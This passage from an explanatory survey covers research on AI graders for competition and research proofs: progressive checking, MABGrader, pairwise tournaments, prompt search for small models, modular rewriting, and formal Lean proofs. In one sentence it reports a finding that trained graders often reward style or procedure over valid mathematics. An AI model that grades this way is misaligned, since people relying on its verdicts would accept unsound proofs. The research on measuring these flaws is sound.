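Huang and colleagues got better results by changing what the grader reads in each pass. In their progressive method, the grader first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it examines each half closely, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so it uses little compute on obviously bad proofs. They tested this on 1,000 competition proofs, counting only those with full marks as sound. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%, while its false rejection rate rose from 8% to 15%.

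Some of these false rejections may have been correct. The researchers read 20 proofs that annotators had given full marks and GPT-5-mini had rejected. In 10 of them the model had found a critical error that the annotators had missed, in 6 it had found a minor error, and in 4 its objection made no sense. If those 20 are typical, the true false rejection rate was closer to 8% than to 15%. Annotator mistakes don't explain the false rejections by smaller models, since 18 of 20 objections by Qwen3-30B made no sense. The researchers judged these cases themselves, which may have favoured their method. A separate model that reviews the grader's objections, like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, could filter out some of the nonsensical ones.

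The drawback is clearest when a system uses the grader to revise its own proofs. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro solve the six 2025 IMO problems and graded its solutions by hand out of 42 points.

| Method | Points | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revise until 12 whole-proof checks find no error | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revise until progressive checks find no error | 22 | 985,000 |

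Progressive checking earned nine more points than a single attempt but used nearly eight times as many tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. It still earned nothing on two of the six problems, and on a third its score fell from 6 to 4. Six problems are too few for a precise comparison, but the final proofs that earned few points had passed all the checks.

### MABGrader: searching over possible grades

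Voting combines grades that a model chose from scratch. MABGrader, a method that Ospanov and colleagues propose, has the model defend every possible grade and then looks for the one with the best defence. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical problem about a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Here each grade from 0 to 7 is a slot machine:

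1. The model writes a justification for each of the eight grades.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates how fair a grade and its justification are. The method converts this rating to a number from 0 to 1.
3. After rating every grade once, the method keeps choosing a grade to rate again until it has done 16 rounds.

At round t, it chooses the grade g with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_g + 0.25\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

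The first term is the grade's average rating so far, and N is the number of times the judge has rated it. The second term is a bonus for grades with few ratings. In round 9, a grade with one rating gets a bonus of 0.52. In round 12, a grade with three ratings gets 0.32. A grade that got one unlucky rating therefore usually gets rated again, while the method drops clearly bad grades early.

The table compares its kappa on Trojan-Bench with the kappa of a majority vote of 16 grades. Each model's vote uses the best of three prompts.

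| Model | Majority vote | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Ospanov and colleagues report a 26.4% improvement over ProofGrader's prompt, but this is an average of the four models' relative gains. The best model didn't improve, and all four remained below the 0.76 agreement between the two experts. For Gemini, the search removed most of the over-scoring, perhaps because it is hard for a model to write a convincing defence of a 6 for a proof that deserves a 1.

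The method can't grade a proof of a new theorem, because both the justifications and the ratings refer to a reference solution and marking scheme. It helps only with problems that have these, which are already the easiest to grade.

### Comparing proofs with each other

Sometimes a system only needs to pick the best of several attempts. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested four ways for o4-mini to choose among eight of its own proofs. It could label each proof correct or incorrect and take any it had labeled correct, or score each from 0 to 7 and take the highest. It could also compare proofs in pairs, either in a knockout tournament or in a longer one that turned the results into ratings.

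A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. Labelling or scoring raised this to about 36%, the longer tournament raised it to 47%, and the knockout was about three points behind the longer tournament. Labelling and scoring stopped improving after about five candidates, while the tournaments kept improving up to eight. These comparisons used 60 problems. On a larger set of 134, the longer tournament beat random choice by 17 points.

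Ma and colleagues found that scoring each proof separately worked better for choosing the best proof than comparing pairs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464 out of 7. The proofs chosen by ProofGrader, which scores each proof separately, averaged 4.14 points. Those chosen by a pass-or-fail grader averaged 2.48, and those with the highest expert grades averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap. It also did better than two methods that compared pairs, a knockout tournament and one that compared every proof with every other.

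The results most likely conflict because ProofGrader had a reference solution and marking scheme, while o4-mini had to score proofs without a marking scheme. A grader without a scheme to define what a 4 or a 6 means may still be able to tell which of two proofs is better. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, scoring proofs separately worked much worse when the grader had no aids. The Open Proof Corpus result is therefore probably the better guide for new problems.

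Whether pairwise methods need more compute than grading depends on the method, although Ma and colleagues describe them as needing much more. For 16 proofs, ProofGrader takes 80 calls because it grades each proof five times, while a full tournament takes 120 comparisons and a knockout takes 15.

According to both projects, pass-or-fail labels are a poor basis for choosing among candidate proofs. When a grader passes several candidates, the labels don't distinguish a complete proof from a barely adequate one. A pass-or-fail grader can also reject the best attempt. In an example from Ma and colleagues, experts gave 6 points to a proof for problem 4 of the 2025 IMO. The scoring grader also gave it 6, but the pass-or-fail grader rejected it over one wrong inequality and one false side claim.

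A tournament picks a winner even if every candidate is wrong, so the winner still needs a separate check. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, 53% of the proofs that the best tournament chose were incorrect. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that combining comparison with single-proof grading worked better than either alone. The combined method used up to millions of tokens. They also trained graders by reinforcement learning, which improved the results on proofs but did not make the graders better at picking solutions with correct final answers. They conclude that current models often reward style or procedure over valid mathematics.

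### Smaller graders with better prompts

Repeated grading is cheaper if a small model can do it. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at grading competition proofs without reference solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini.

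Most of the difference came from false acceptances. The small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues found two common causes. Sometimes the grader repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and agreed with it. Other times it invented the missing argument, then passed the proof as if the argument had been there.

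The researchers used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that prevent these mistakes. One prompt asks the grader to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs a specific repair, so the grader's habit of filling gaps helps it find errors. With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors at least once, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. Another model had labelled the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels by hand.

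These prompts wrongly reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, which is too many to use them alone. The researchers therefore built a second set for ordinary grading, which uses 12 calls per proof, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones. A proof passes if at least eight calls accept it, a compromise between a majority vote and unanimity. On ProofBench, this method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in three repeated runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

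That let the small model match or beat the large ones on some of the tests. But the large models weren't given the 12 prompts, so the experiment compares 12 cheap calls with one expensive call and doesn't show how well a large model would do with the same prompts. Even with the prompts, the small model misgrades about 15% of proofs, averaged over sound and flawed ones.

Training on expert labels can also make a grader more reliable. The Open Proof Corpus team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their human-graded proofs, which raised its single-pass accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8% on proofs from the same kinds of problems. The gain was smaller elsewhere. Ospanov and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on proofs with planted errors. Its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with a reference solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. The model had apparently learned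 to apply a marking scheme but not to find errors on its own.

### Rewriting proofs into modules

A long proof is hard to check partly because the grader has to keep track of what each step relies on. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof in a stricter form before grading. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary language, but it is divided into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. The grader checks one module at a time, assuming that any other modules cited in it are correct. Another model call then filters out objections that are too minor to count.

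In one solution to a 2024 IMO problem, an early step shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it showed that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The two claims are far apart in the original proof, but the modular version puts the early result next to the lemma that misuses it, and the grader catches the mistake.

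On Hard2Verify, the method and ordinary grading found about the same share of wrong steps, roughly 90% after eight runs. The method raised 28% fewer false objections per proof. The gains were clearer on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected an error. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, found more of these errors with the modules than without them, but both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. An error counted as found if the grader named the right lemma or theorem, even if its objection was wrong, so the true share of missed errors may be higher.

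They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of them and ordinary grading found 54%, a difference of about three errors that could easily be due to chance. About three quarters of each method's objections were correct. Further runs raised the modular method's share to 71% but hardly helped ordinary grading, which suggests that ordinary grading kept missing the same errors.

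The rewriting adds a source of mistakes. A model that fills in a gap or corrects a false claim while rewriting gives the grader a better proof than the original. An optional step compares the two versions and repairs differences, but another model call does the comparing. The method also needs at least one call per module, on top of the rewriting. With GPT-5.5, the researchers saved money by rewriting each proof only once and reusing that version in every run, so an unfaithful rewrite would have affected all the runs.

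### The case for formal proof

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that measuring how well models grade informal proofs is the wrong goal. The argument has four steps:

1. People use AI graders because they can't check long arguments line by line. Once a proof is formal, nobody needs to.
2. The hard part is translating the theorem's statement faithfully. An AI agent can then search for a formal proof of it.
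3. Lean checks that proof mechanically. Several AI graders can agree and all be wrong, but Lean's verdict doesn't depend on any model's opinion.
4. The only remaining task for a judge is to decide whether the formal statement is the theorem that people meant.

Miranda therefore criticises QEDBench for spending over 1,000 hours of expert time on a question that Lean answers for free.

The third step is the strongest because only Lean removes the flaws that a grader never notices. The checking is automatic, but someone has to produce the formal proof first. Barkallah and colleagues write that formalising research can take months or years of expert effort, even with extensive AI help. The libraries of formal definitions also leave out much of modern mathematics. In a 2025 comparison in *The Open Proof Corpus*, the best formal model proved fewer than 19% of a set of Putnam problems in Lean, while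 Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a subset in ordinary prose. Huang and colleagues cite a formal system that needed hundreds of calls and millions of tokens per Putnam problem.

Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. By October 2026, OpenAI could supply Lean code for about 45% of its 722 manuscripts, and Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups. For new theorems, Miranda's argument is already much stronger than it was in 2025. But most of OpenAI's manuscripts still lacked a complete formal proof, and someone has to judge the prose in those manuscripts until they have one.

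Miranda's plan is also limited because a Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, while a grader often has to judge whether a particular informal argument for it is sound. For example, Theorem 17 in Castillo-Ramirez's article still seems to hold, although its published proof was wrong. A student who proves a true theorem with a false lemma should lose marks, even if an AI agent can prove the theorem another way. To check the student's own argument, the agent would have to translate every step faithfully into Lean. If that failed, the cause could be an error in the proof, a gap in Lean's library or a poor translation.

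Deciding whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem still requires informal judgment. Miranda accepts this, and writes that AI agents mostly can't yet produce formal theorems that cover everything they should. A statement is much shorter than a proof, so an expert can check it more quickly. But an AI grader could accept a wrong statement just as it accepts a wrong proof, and a correct Lean proof of that statement would then seem to establish the intended theorem with certainty.

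Checking arguments formally mostly doesn't work outside mathematics. Suppose an essay argues that a tariff caused a recession. Someone could write its premises in formal logic, and a program could confirm that the conclusion follows from them. But a critic would probably dispute the premises, for example by questioning the trade figures or arguing that a banking crisis would have caused the recession anyway. Checking the logic can't settle that. Legal judgments, medical advice and policy debates have the same problem. For these arguments, developers have to rely on better informal grading, including debate, which can bring out objections that a single grader would miss. Barkallah and colleagues expect that splitting an argument into explicit premises and conclusions would also help in the empirical sciences, but they have tested it only on mathematical proofs.
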